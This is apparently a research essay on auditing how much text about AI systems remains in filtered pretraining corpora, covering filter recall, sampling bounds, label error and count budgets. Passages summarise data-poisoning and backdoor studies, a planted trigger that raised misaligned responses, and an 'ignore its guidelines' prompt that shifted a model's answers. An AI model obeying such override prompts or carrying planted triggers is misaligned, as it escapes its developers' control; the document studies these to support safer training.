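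Passing mentions get through because most filters judge a document as a whole. A document with only one term from the biology blocklist stayed in the corpus because the rule required two. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with Wikipedia in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They assigned each article to a single topic and removed the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. When they also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, the model got even worse at biology, so it had apparently been learning biology from articles filed under other topics.

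A filter that misses a text will also miss every identical copy of it, so copying makes these gaps larger. If a chatbot's opening disclaimer avoids the blocklist and 250 websites have pasted it into their pages, all 250 pages stay in the corpus. Removing duplicate pages beforehand doesn't solve this if the rest of each page is different.

The text left after filtering can therefore be more one-sided than the original text, because few sober articles remain to offset the stories and first-person statements.

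### Why a second filter may add little

A developer can run two filters and remove every document that either of them flags. If their errors are independent, their miss rates multiply:

*K* = (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × *p* × *N*

Two filters with 99% recall would then miss only one target in 10,000, leaving 1,000 documents in the example corpus instead of 100,000. A third filter with the same recall would reduce that to 10. In theory, adding filters is an easy way to reach the recall that the count rule requires.

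But the second factor should be the share of the *first filter's misses* that the second filter also misses. Suppose that 0.5% of the target documents are stories or paraphrases that neither filter detects, and that each filter's other misses are random. Each filter still has 99% recall when tested separately, but together they leave about 50,250 documents, roughly 50 times as many as if all their misses were independent. A third filter that also missed those stories and paraphrases would remove only about 250 of the remaining documents.

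The two filtering stages used by O'Brien and colleagues probably miss many of the same documents. They took the blocklist's terms from the same scientific papers they used to train the classifier. They also trained the classifier on web pages, but only on ones the blocklist had flagged, so its training data included no relevant web pages that the blocklist had missed. Those are the pages a second filter needs to catch. Filters built from different material, such as one based on technical articles and another on labelled fiction in several languages, should miss fewer of the same documents, though the developer would still have to measure the overlap.

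Their pipeline also combines the stages in the opposite way, removing a document only if both flag it. A document that either stage misses therefore stays in the corpus, so two independent stages with 98% recall each would have a combined recall of about 96%.

The same blind spots can hide the problem from evaluators of the finished model. Glarou and Jaggi used one classifier both to filter their corpus and to choose some of their test texts, and caution that the two may share errors. Medical text that the classifier doesn't recognise would stay in the training data and be missing from those tests. They therefore also tested their models on outside medical texts and exam questions.

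### Confining what the missed documents teach

Another approach accepts that some target documents will get through and tries to limit where in the model their effect ends up. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of every layer for the target subject and delete it after training. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, treats documents in three ways:

- If a document is clearly on the target subject, training on it changes only the reserved parameters.
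- If a document is clearly on something else, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- If the label is uncertain, training proceeds as usual and can change any parameter.

A missed document falls into the third group. Most of what the model learns from it still ends up in the reserved parameters, because they already specialise in the subject. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring the updates that unlabelled documents would cause. For target documents, these updates were much larger in the reserved parameters, relative to their size, than in the rest.

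The main test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. The model had 64 million parameters, and the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled during training. After the reserved part was deleted, the model predicted Spanish about as well as one that had trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

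Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of these two numbers leakage. Here it is 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. An ordinary filter has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5% and 2%.

With *L* for leakage, the effective residual count would be

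*L* × (1 − *r*) × *p* × *N*

At a leakage of 1%, a model would learn roughly as much from the 100,000 documents missed by a filter with 99% recall as it normally would from 1,000. For *B* = 100, the required recall would fall from 99.999% to 99.9%. The effective number of documents still grows with the corpus unless leakage falls too. Leakage did fall as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues contrast this with ordinary filtering, which they expect to need increasingly accurate classifiers if a fixed number of documents is enough.

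This evidence is limited because the models were so small. The largest, trained on Wikipedia with biology as the target, had 254 million parameters and was tested only on how well it predicted text. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because it has its own vocabulary. A habit such as speaking as an AI uses the same words as other text, so it might not be confined as neatly to one part of the model.

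Removing biology this way gave a better trade-off than either of their filters, because the model was worse at biology at any given level of general performance. Bringing its biology back to the unfiltered level took 350 steps of further training on a mixture that was half biology, the same as for the stricter filter. A model that had unlearned biology after ordinary training needed only 50. The method slowed general learning by about 5% to 6%.

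The method doesn't produce a restricted corpus, though, because the model has to train on the labelled target text so that the reserved parameters can specialise. That may suit a developer who only cares about the finished model, but it rules the method out for a researcher who needs a model that has never trained on text about AI.

### Training against the subject

Glarou and Jaggi keep the filter but also use some of the documents it removes. After every 50 normal training steps on the filtered corpus, they take one step on strongly medical text from those documents to make the model worse at predicting it. They tested this on models with 113 million to about one billion parameters.

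The resulting models were harder to retrain. The largest needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Both amounts are small, and the larger is about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

This method doesn't remove the classifier's false negatives. A medical document that the classifier misses stays in the normal training data and is absent from the documents that the model trains against. Glarou and Jaggi say that suppression can counteract such a document only if suppression generalizes beyond the texts it uses. It did generalize to outside medical papers and exam questions. But they didn't vary the classifier's quality, so they can't say how many misses the method can tolerate.

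An experiment without any filter gives a rough idea of how suppression handles missed documents, since every medical document is then a miss. In the 113-million-parameter model, suppression alone still made medical knowledge harder to restore, but combining it with filtering worked much better for the same loss in general performance. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that filtering becomes more important at larger scales, because a larger model might have room to learn from the missed documents despite the suppression. False positives also do more harm than under ordinary filtering, because the model loses a harmless document from its normal training and, if the classifier scored it highly enough, also trains against it.

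## What a sample of the corpus can certify

Developers rarely know a filter's recall on ordinary web text, but an auditor can check the result more directly by drawing documents at random from the filtered corpus and reading them. This works well for a limit on the residual fraction, but no sample small enough to read can show that a large corpus meets a limit of 100 documents.

### Thirty thousand documents without a hit

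Suppose an auditor reads *n* random documents and none of them is about AI systems. If the residual fraction is *f*, each document has a chance of 1 − *f* of being about something else, so the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

By convention, the auditor rules out any *f* that would give a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The largest *f* that remains is the 95% upper bound:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

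The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient has had a side effect. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, apply it to filters. They calculate that 299 documents without a hit are enough to show that the fraction is at most 1%, and 598 to show that it is at most 0.5%.

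The bound doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. A clean sample of 30,000 documents gives a bound of 0.01% whether the corpus has one billion documents or ten billion, so sampling is an easy way to check a percentage limit. But 0.01% is 100,000 documents in the smaller corpus and a million in the larger one, and the clean sample doesn't rule out either number.

A single hit among the 30,000 raises the bound for the smaller corpus from 100,000 documents to about 158,000, and two hits raise it to 210,000. Even if the corpus had only 50,000 residual documents, half the limit, 78% of samples would contain at least one. A developer who wants to pass reliably therefore needs a much cleaner corpus than the limit requires, or a larger sample.

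### The sample needed for a count

For a limit on the count, the auditor needs the chance of missing all *K* residual documents. Someone who reads *n* of the *N* documents misses any particular one with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and misses all of them with a probability of about

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*

With 100 residual documents in a corpus of one billion, a sample of 30,000 misses every one of them 99.7% of the time. It would catch any of them only about 0.3% of the time. Setting the expression to 5% and solving for *n* gives the sample the auditor needs:

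*n* = *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*K*))

| Residual documents to rule out | Share of the corpus to read | Sample from 1 billion documents | Sample from 10 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 0.003% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 or more | 0.03% | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 1,000 or more | 0.3% | 3 million | 30 million |
| 250 or more | 1.2% | 12 million | 119 million |
| 100 or more | 3% | 30 million | 295 million |
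| 10 or more | 26% | 259 million | 2.6 billion |
| 1 or more | 95% | 950 million | 9.5 billion |

At one minute per document, 30,000 documents would take one person 500 hours. Thirty million would take about 250 working years.

Even then, the audit would reject many corpora that are well within the limit. With only 23 residual documents in the corpus, a sample of 30 million contains at least one about half the time. If the developer then improves the filter using what the auditor found, the auditor can't use the old sample to certify the new corpus. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a fresh sample in that case, because the developer has fitted the new filter to the old sample.

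Choosing which documents to read more cleverly can't greatly reduce the number the auditor must read, unless the auditor knows something about where the residual documents are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by comparing a clean corpus of *N* documents with a copy in which *K* random documents are replaced by residual ones. The two corpora look identical until the auditor reads one of the replacements, so any strategy that passes the clean corpus too early will also pass the other one. If the audit may wrongly pass a bad corpus or wrongly fail a clean one 5% of the time each, the auditor has to read at least 0.9 × *N*/*K* documents on average. For 100 residual documents in a billion, that is 9 million.

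Reading the documents that the filter removed shows the filter's precision, but not how many targets remain in the corpus.

Measuring the filter's recall requires a sample of the same size. A limit of 100 residual documents in the example corpus requires a recall of 99.999%. By the rule of three, an auditor can confirm that recall only if the filter caught every one of 300,000 randomly chosen targets. Since 1% of the unfiltered documents are targets, finding that many takes a random sample of 30 million documents. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) gives the general rule that a random sample for estimating recall to a given precision has to grow in inverse proportion to the share of targets.

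Lawyers have argued for years about what a sample can certify, because they have to find the documents relevant to a case in very large collections. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors of greatly exaggerating how accurately samples can measure recall. It argues that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a random sample of 385 documents includes about four relevant ones.

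### Reading where the filter was unsure

An auditor usually knows something about where the residual documents are, because a document that scored just below the filter's cut-off is more likely to be a missed target than one far below it. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the corpus into groups by score and reads a larger share of the higher-scoring groups. The estimate for the whole corpus weights each group's rate of missed targets by the group's size.

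This can make estimates much more precise. In a simulation for *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), researchers at Australia's central bank drew 60 texts from each of ten strata and estimated a classifier's recall. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for ordinary random samples. Marchant and Rubinstein also adjust the sampling after every batch of labels to focus on where new labels are most informative.

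A guarantee is harder to improve than an estimate. Suppose that 10 million of the example corpus's one billion documents score just below the cut-off and 990 million score far below it. To rule out 50 or more residual documents in each stratum, with the 5% error divided equally between them, the auditor must read 7.1% of each, or 711,000 documents near the cut-off and 70 million in the rest. That is more than twice as many as the plain random sample needs. If the auditor instead assumes that the low-scoring stratum contains no residual documents, 295,000 documents near the cut-off are enough, but this hundredfold saving over the plain random sample comes entirely from the assumption.

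Sampling by filter score fails for documents the filter doesn't recognise. A novel that calls its thinking machine "the ship" may score near zero, like a page of gardening tips. The auditor can add a small sample from the low-scoring stratum, but 30,000 documents from there would again have only a 0.3% chance of including any of 100 such novels. If one did turn up, the estimate would count it as 33,000 documents. The estimate would usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

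Scores from a different, stronger classifier should reveal more than the filter's own scores. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a language model, compares classifiers with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on the same labels to pick out useful factual documents. The two did about equally well on standard measures but ranked documents quite differently, and the smaller one had rejected valuable text.

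Running the larger classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The developers first used a series of less compute-intensive filters, which reduced the compute required more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant documents. That tradeoff works well for collecting useful text, but an auditor looking for 100,000 residual documents would miss about 5,000 of them before the larger classifier scored anything.

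### Searching the whole corpus for a phrase

An auditor looking for exact wording can search an index of every document instead of sampling. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count them by finding the first and last. It can also retrieve the documents that contain them.

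The index takes 7 bytes per token, so the example corpus would need about 8.5 terabytes if its documents were as long as those of O'Brien and colleagues. Searching needs no GPU, and it needs little memory because the index can stay on disk. The researchers indexed 5 trillion tokens from four public corpora this way. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed index to make petabytes of text searchable, and *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) combines a search engine with exact counts of features such as document lengths, languages and web domains.

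Phrase search is far better than sampling at finding rare text with known wording. Šekrst counted 742 occurrences of "as an AI language model" in Dolma. If Dolma's documents are also about 1,220 tokens long, it has about 2.1 billion of them, and a random sample of 30,000 would have at most a 1% chance of including one with the phrase.

This assumes that the auditor knows what to search for. A count of zero shows that a string is absent, but the same idea may still be there in other words. The count is also worth little if the phrase was on the filter's blocklist, because the filter has already removed every document that contains it. The auditor therefore needs phrases that the filter's designers didn't use. Some search tools allow small differences in wording. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) mentions one for the ROOTS corpus, but an approximate search for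 "as an AI language model" still won't find "I was built to answer questions".

A random sample can show an auditor what to search for. If it turns up a chatbot disclaimer that the filter missed, the auditor can search for the disclaimer's sentences and find every page that copied it. One sampled document can therefore lead to the removal of all its copies, although certifying the cleaned corpus would take a new sample.

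### Estimating what two detectors both missed

In capture-recapture, ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. An auditor can use the same method to estimate how many unwanted documents remain in a filtered corpus, by running two detectors on it, such as a classifier and a set of search phrases, and confirming what they find.

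Suppose that detector A finds 600 residual documents, detector B finds 500, and 300 of these are the same. A found 300 of B's 500 documents, so its recall is apparently 60%. If 600 documents are 60% of the total, there are 1,000. In general,

total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

The detectors found 800 different documents between them, which leaves an estimated 200 that both missed. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) works out the statistics for two people looking for papers to include in a literature survey. Their searches have to be independent, meaning that whether one person finds a document doesn't change the chance that the other does.

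Text detectors are rarely independent because they tend to miss the same documents, which is also why a second filter often adds little. Suppose the corpus has 2,000 residual documents. A finds 60% and B finds 50% of the 1,000 that use ordinary AI vocabulary, but they find only 6% and 5% of the 1,000 that don't. Even if the detectors are independent within each group, A will find about 660 documents and B about 550, with about 303 found by both. The formula then gives a total of 1,198. The auditor would conclude that about 290 documents had escaped, when the true number is nearly 1,100.

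More detectors don't necessarily solve this. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related estimator to decide when reviewers of a large collection can stop reading. In simulations, a cautious version based on the 95% confidence interval reached similar recall to earlier methods with less reading. But a confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it won't widen to include stories that none of the detectors can recognise.

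False positives, by contrast, raise the estimate. If A's list also contained 600 harmless documents and the auditor didn't check the list, the formula would give 2,000 instead of 1,000.

A random sample that someone reads in full is an independent detector by design, because the documents are drawn without regard to their text. A sample of 30,000 documents from the unfiltered example corpus would contain about 300 targets, and the auditor could check how many of those the filter had removed. With so few targets, even if the filter had removed them all, its recall could still be as low as 99% by the rule of three.

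### When the labels are wrong

These calculations assume that the auditor labels every document correctly, but two careful readers may disagree about what counts as a residual document. In the corpus that Rathi and Radford filtered, the share of medical documents ranged from 18% to 77% depending on the definition, so the auditor has to write down a definition first.

Since nobody will read 30 million documents by hand, a language model would do most of the labelling. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is another name for its recall, and specificity is the share of harmless documents that it correctly leaves alone. In a sample of *n* documents, the expected number of flags is

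*n* × [*f* × sensitivity + (1 − *f*) × (1 − specificity)]

Epidemiologists use this formula to judge whether a disease has become rare enough to call the programme against it a success, as in *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*. When almost nobody has the disease, most positive results are false.

The same happens in an audit. If the residual fraction is 0.01%, a sample of 30,000 documents contains about three residual ones. A very good labeller, with 99.9% specificity, would also flag about 30 harmless documents. In the sample of 30 million needed to check a limit of 100 documents, the same labeller would flag about 30,000 harmless documents, and there would still be only about three residual ones to find. Even with 99.9999% specificity, it would produce about ten false hits for every true one.

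A standard correction recovers the true rate from the flagged share, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains:

*f* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a labeller with a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 95% flags 33 of 30,000 documents, the corrected fraction is about 0.01%. It rises to 0.06% if the specificity is 99.95% and falls to zero if it is 99.89%. The auditor would have to know the specificity to within about a hundredth of a percentage point, which takes roughly 100,000 correctly labelled harmless documents, more than three times as many as the audit sampled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the labeller is poor at telling the two kinds of document apart, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

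Another approach is to allow some false hits and pass the corpus if the number of flagged documents does not exceed a set maximum. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes how to calculate that maximum when a test for an animal disease produces both false positives and false negatives. This requires a larger sample. With a specificity of exactly 99.9%, an auditor who wants to show that the residual fraction is below 0.01% would need about 300,000 documents instead of 30,000, and a perfectly clean corpus would still pass only about half the time.

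It is usually better for people to read everything the model flags. For the sample of 30 million, that is about 30,000 documents, or 500 hours at a minute each. Reliable readers will remove the false hits, but they won't see the residual documents that the model failed to flag.

If the labeller sometimes misses residual documents, the auditor can compensate by enlarging the sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if the labeller recognises each residual document with a probability of at least *s*, dividing the upper bound on the fraction by *s* keeps it valid. The same reasoning applies to a count, because a residual document is found only if the auditor draws it and the labeller recognises it. Ruling out 100 documents in a billion takes a sample of 30 million documents with a perfect labeller, 37 million if *s* is 80%, and 148 million if *s* is 20%.

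Sensitivities as low as 20% do occur. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that checked the work of AI agents caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns, and in one batch flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a labeller reveals nothing about the true rate. This is consistent with Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, whose bound requires the auditor to already know a minimum sensitivity that holds for each document, not just on average. If the labeller never recognises an AI that describes itself without technical terms, *s* is zero for those documents, and no sample size can make up for it.

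## Setting a limit on residual self-description

Before building a filter, a developer has to decide how many residual documents are too many, even if no auditor can later prove that the corpus meets the limit. The limit could be a percentage, a number of documents or zero. The developer could also leave the data unfiltered and limit what the trained model does.

### Published limits

No developer, standards body or regulator is known to have set a numerical limit on residual text about AI systems, though a company's internal rules or a European or American standard may contain one.

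The closest thing to such a limit is a set of limits on other unwanted text in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services. Before using a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a provider must check a random sample of it and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96% of 4,000 or more randomly chosen items must pass a manual check, and at least 98% of a sample containing a tenth of all the data must pass an automated check. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, from incitement and discrimination to leaked trade secrets, but does not include text about AI.

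These limits are all percentages. A 4% failure rate is 40 million documents in the example corpus of one billion and 400 million in a corpus of ten billion, though a manual sample of 4,000 is enough for either. The automated check's sample, by contrast, grows with the corpus. If the example corpus contained only 100 residual documents, a sample of a tenth of it would almost certainly include some of them. But the check relies on keywords and classifiers, which may not detect documents that a similar filter has missed.

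The standard is stricter about data that people have annotated to teach a model particular tasks. If a manual sample from a batch contains any illegal or unhealthy content, the provider must discard the whole batch. The standard also requires at least 90% of the model's sampled outputs to be free of all 31 risks.

A related Chinese standard covers text written by AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, providers should label such text with the model version and the time of acquisition when they use it for fine-tuning, and should filter out samples with security risks. The labels could help an auditor find chatbot disclaimers, but they don't limit their number.

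### Between a fixed percentage and a fixed count

A fixed percentage limit works best when the number of competing documents grows with the corpus, or when a model trains for so long that it forgets most of what it learned early on. It fails if the number of competing documents stays fixed, or if the larger corpus pushes the number of residual documents past a threshold.

A percentage limit that seems safe when tested on a small corpus may still fail on a larger one. In *Homeopathic Learning*, the same fraction of planted examples could produce a high rate of German answers in a large training set and none in a small one.

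An obvious alternative is a percentage that shrinks as the corpus grows. If a developer accepts the fraction *f*₀ in a corpus of *N*₀ documents, the limit for a corpus of *N* documents could be

*f* = *f*₀ × (*N*₀ / *N*)^*g*

The exponent *g* determines how fast the percentage shrinks as the corpus grows. The percentage stays fixed when *g* = 0, while at *g* = 1 it shrinks as fast as the corpus grows, so the permitted number of documents stays the same. Setting *g* = 1 is therefore equivalent to using a count budget, which is a limit stated as a number of documents. The table starts from 0.01% of one billion documents.

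| Exponent *g* | 1 billion documents | 10 billion documents | 100 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed percentage) | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 320,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.74 | 100,000 | 180,000 | 340,000 |
| 1 (count budget) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The right exponent depends on how quickly the minimum effective count grows with the corpus. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a hundredfold increase in data raised the required number of planted examples by about 17%, which corresponds to a *g* of 0.97. Their pretraining runs can't rule out a 20% increase in that number each time the corpus doubles, which corresponds to a *g* of 0.74. The experiments with invented biographies suggest a *g* near 0 for a model of fixed size learning a large number of separate facts.

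Nobody has measured *g* for self-description. A developer who sets it too low lets in too many documents, while one who sets it too high spends more on filtering than necessary. A *g* of 1 is therefore the cautious choice, and at that value it is simpler to state the limit as a number of documents.

A count budget works best for rare, repetitive text that has little other text competing with it, such as the gibberish documents. Its main weakness is that someone has to choose the number, and a poor choice makes it no safer than a poorly chosen percentage limit.

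### Zero tolerance and limits on behaviour

Zero tolerance makes sense for exact wording, because an auditor can search the whole corpus for a phrase. It also suits a researcher who needs a comparison model that never trained on text about AI, at least if the corpus is small enough to read. But no developer can show that a web corpus contains nothing about a whole subject. Zero tolerance also encourages very broad filters, which may remove competing documents.

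A model can learn self-description from post-training data even if its pretraining corpus contains none. The conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 contain "as an AI language model" 1,737 times, so a developer who wants no self-description in the finished model has to apply the limit to post-training data too.

A limit on behaviour avoids the problem of counting documents. The developer trains the model, tests how it describes itself and accepts any corpus that produces an acceptable result. This is the most direct approach, and it would detect effects that depend on combinations of documents. But the developer can run the test only after paying for training, and the result depends heavily on the questions used.

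Šekrst asked the finished OLMo assistant whether it was conscious, using several wordings 25 times each. It answered no 23 times when asked plainly, but only 15 times when asked for one word without hedging. When told to ignore its guidelines, it answered yes 19 times. This model could pass or fail a limit on claims of consciousness depending on which wording the developer chose.

Tests with ordinary prompts can also miss a problem that another prompt exposes. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, a model gave misaligned responses 15.7% of the time under the unusual instruction from its training data, but only 4.5% under a normal assistant instruction. It would have passed a 5% limit tested only with the normal instruction. A behavioural limit therefore works better alongside a data limit than in place of one.

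### What the budget should count

Documents are the natural unit for a count budget, but much of the research uses tokens. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, for example, expresses the planted rate as a share of tokens. Converting between the two depends on document length. If documents in the example corpus average 1,220 tokens, 0.01% of its tokens is 122 million. That is about 73,000 documents as long as those in the gibberish experiments, or 2.3 million first-person comments of the length used in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

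Counting tokens may exaggerate the influence of long documents, since a novel with one line of self-description isn't a thousand times as influential as a page with the same line. Counting documents avoids this and fits the hypothesis that the number of training steps with relevant text matters most. But a document containing 50 chatbot answers would count only once, so an auditor should report both counts.

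Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-duplicates are often missed. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how much near-duplicates add to memorisation. They inserted 100-token sequences into books, fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books, and tried to tell from the model's predictions which sequences it had trained on. On their measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect identification scores 1. Ten exact copies gave a score of 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. One exact copy plus nine with four tokens changed in each gave 0.87, and changing 32 tokens in each of the nine gave 0.68.

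Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), which covers related research, reports that copies with 10% of their text changed have 60% to 80% of the effect of exact copies on memorisation. If memorisation is a good guide to how models learn habits, counting 50 altered copies of a disclaimer as one document would be far too lenient. It may not be a good guide, because a habit is different from a memorised string, and varied wording could even teach a habit better than exact copies do.

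A document that appears twice during training gives the model two chances to learn from it. Repetition clearly strengthened models' memory of benchmark questions, but a second pass over the comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* added little. Until someone tests the effect of repetition with small numbers of documents, it is safer to count each pass toward the limit.

Under a single total, many pages that repeat one claim count the same as many pages that each make a different one. A developer could also set a smaller limit for each claim, but somebody would then have to decide which documents make the same claim.

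Phrases such as "the chatbot said" occur 1,415 times in Dolma, according to Šekrst. They describe a machine's speech from the outside, and the OLMo base model seems to have learned mainly this view. For every 100 continuations that referred to an AI in the third person, the model at the end of pretraining wrote about 6 with first-person statements about being an AI. The finished assistant wrote 195. This suggests that a mention should count for less than self-description but still count, since documents about AI systems changed the choices of the models trained by Tice and colleagues.

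Searching for phrases can't reliably identify chatbot self-description. "I don't have feelings" occurs about 900 times in the Pile, which contains hardly any chatbot text, so most of those sentences were presumably written by people about people.

In experiments by Tice and colleagues, half a billion tokens of positive text in midtraining lowered misaligned choices by 21 points, measured after post-training, while 5.5 billion tokens spread over the whole of training lowered them by 29. As a rough estimate, the late text had about eight times the effect per token. For negative text in base models, the same calculation gives a factor of about 40.

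Neither factor is reliable, because an effect can level off long before the model has trained on all the text, which makes the larger amount look weaker per token. A positive weight also can't represent the effect of the negative text after post-training, because the direction of that effect depended on when the model trained on the text.

### One set of documents, three totals

A weighted budget multiplies the number of documents in each group by a weight and adds up the results:

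*W* = *n*₁ × *w*₁ + *n*₂ × *w*₂ + ...

Suppose an auditor finds 500 residual documents, most of them news reports about AI. The rest are differently worded self-descriptions, slightly altered copies of one chatbot disclaimer, stories with an AI narrator, and ten self-descriptions in the midtraining data, which the model trains on twice.

Under the lenient weights, the disclaimers count as a single document, news and fiction count as zero, and late or repeated text gets no extra weight. Under the middle weights, each altered copy counts as 0.8 of a document, a story as 0.5 and a news report as 0.1. A midtraining document counts as 16, because it is eight times as influential and appears twice. The strict weights use the factor of 40 for late text, so the same document counts as 80.

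| Group | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 differently worded self-descriptions | 20 × 1 = 20 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
| 50 altered copies of one disclaimer | 50 × 0.02 = 1 | 50 × 0.8 = 40 | 50 × 1 = 50 |
| 20 stories with an AI narrator | 20 × 0 = 0 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
| 400 news reports about AI | 400 × 0 = 0 | 400 × 0.1 = 40 | 400 × 0.5 = 200 |
| 10 self-descriptions in midtraining, two passes | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 16 = 160 | 10 × 80 = 800 |
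| **Total** | **31** | **270** | **1,090** |

The same documents produce totals that differ by a factor of 35. With a budget of 100, the corpus passes under the lenient weights and fails under the other two. It would also fail a plain count of 500, mainly because of news reports that may not matter much. Under the middle weights, the ten midtraining documents make up 59% of the total, so removing them would lower it more than removing all 400 news reports.

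Each weight is at least plausible. Even the zero for news has some support, since *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that third-person comments had almost no effect in a small model. But that leaves a developer free to keep adjusting the weights after seeing the documents until the corpus passes. The weights therefore need to be fixed before the audit, and the auditor should publish the unweighted number of documents in each group so that others can apply their own weights.

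A sum is also valid only if documents don't affect each other. In *Homeopathic Learning*, clean number lists made planted lists more effective, so the same residual documents could have different effects in two corpora with the same total.

### Deriving the number

A developer could base the budget *B* on the minimum effective count *M*, measured by planting different numbers of self-descriptions in the training data of test models, and divide it by a safety margin *s*:

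*B* = *M* / *s*

Suppose that 1,000 planted documents have a measurable effect in the test models but 300 do not. The real threshold could be barely above 300, so taking *M* as 1,000 requires a margin of about 3.3. The production model may also need fewer documents than a small test model. In one fine-tuning study, the required number fell from about 23 to 15 as the model grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which suggests another factor of about 1.5. Multiplying the two factors gives a margin of 5 and a budget of 200 documents.

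The correction for size is a guess, because the production model may be a hundred times as large as the test model. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining's influence grows with model size and the amount of data.

The rest of the training data can matter even more. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, needed about 50,000 planted number lists to pick up the habit of answering in German when it trained only on those lists. It needed only a few thousand in a set of 30,000 examples that included clean lists. If the developer measures *M* without the text that will surround the residual documents, a further factor of ten would not be excessive.

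That would reduce the budget from 200 documents to 20. With ten million target documents in the example corpus, the filter would then need a recall of 99.9998%. Training the test models on the developer's own filtered corpus is far better, because it removes the need for that factor. Because margins multiply, a developer who adds one for every uncertainty will end up with a budget that no filter can meet.

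Nobody has yet measured *M* for self-description, and substituting the 100 to 250 documents from the gibberish experiments could make the limit much too strict. Those documents all taught one easy habit without competition, whereas self-descriptions are varied and often contradict each other. It typically took thousands of documents to make models treat the invented claims in *Believe It or Not* as true, and several hundred scattered chatbot phrases weren't enough to make the OLMo base model use them habitually.

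The same number could also be too lax. A gibberish backdoor does nothing until someone types a rare phrase, whereas a self-description could affect any conversation in which the model acts as an AI assistant. A filter may also have removed most of the text that contradicts the self-description, and post-training could reinforce it.

The size of the effect matters too. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model's output was visibly gibberish. A developer might worry about a much smaller change, such as a model that is 5% more likely to describe itself as deceptive, and fewer documents might be enough to cause it. The gibberish result is a good reason to take small document counts seriously, but the count it found shouldn't be used as the limit.

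### Adding good descriptions instead

One objection to such limits is that adding positive text worked better than filtering for Tice and colleagues and is much easier. This is a strong argument for a developer who wants a well-behaved assistant and doesn't mind if it knows a lot about AI. Such a developer has more to gain from choosing what the model learns about itself than from lowering the residual count from 100,000 to 1,000.

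One objection to adding descriptions is that it defeats the purpose of a model meant to have no description of itself. This is convincing for research models and for base models that will never become chatbots. It is weaker for an assistant, because post-training normally tells the model that it is an AI, so a restricted corpus only delays the self-description. The delay may still be useful if the developer wants to control where the model first learns about itself, but that narrower goal does not rule out adding carefully chosen descriptions later.

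Adding positive descriptions of AI also doesn't remove what a model has learned from other documents. A story about an honest AI may compete with a story about a deceptive one, but the model will still know how overseers monitor its reasoning. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be best to combine adding positive text, putting existing discussion of misalignment in a different context, and filtering out selected harmful material. A developer could then set a strict limit on that harmful material and a looser one on everything else.

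### What an audit report should state

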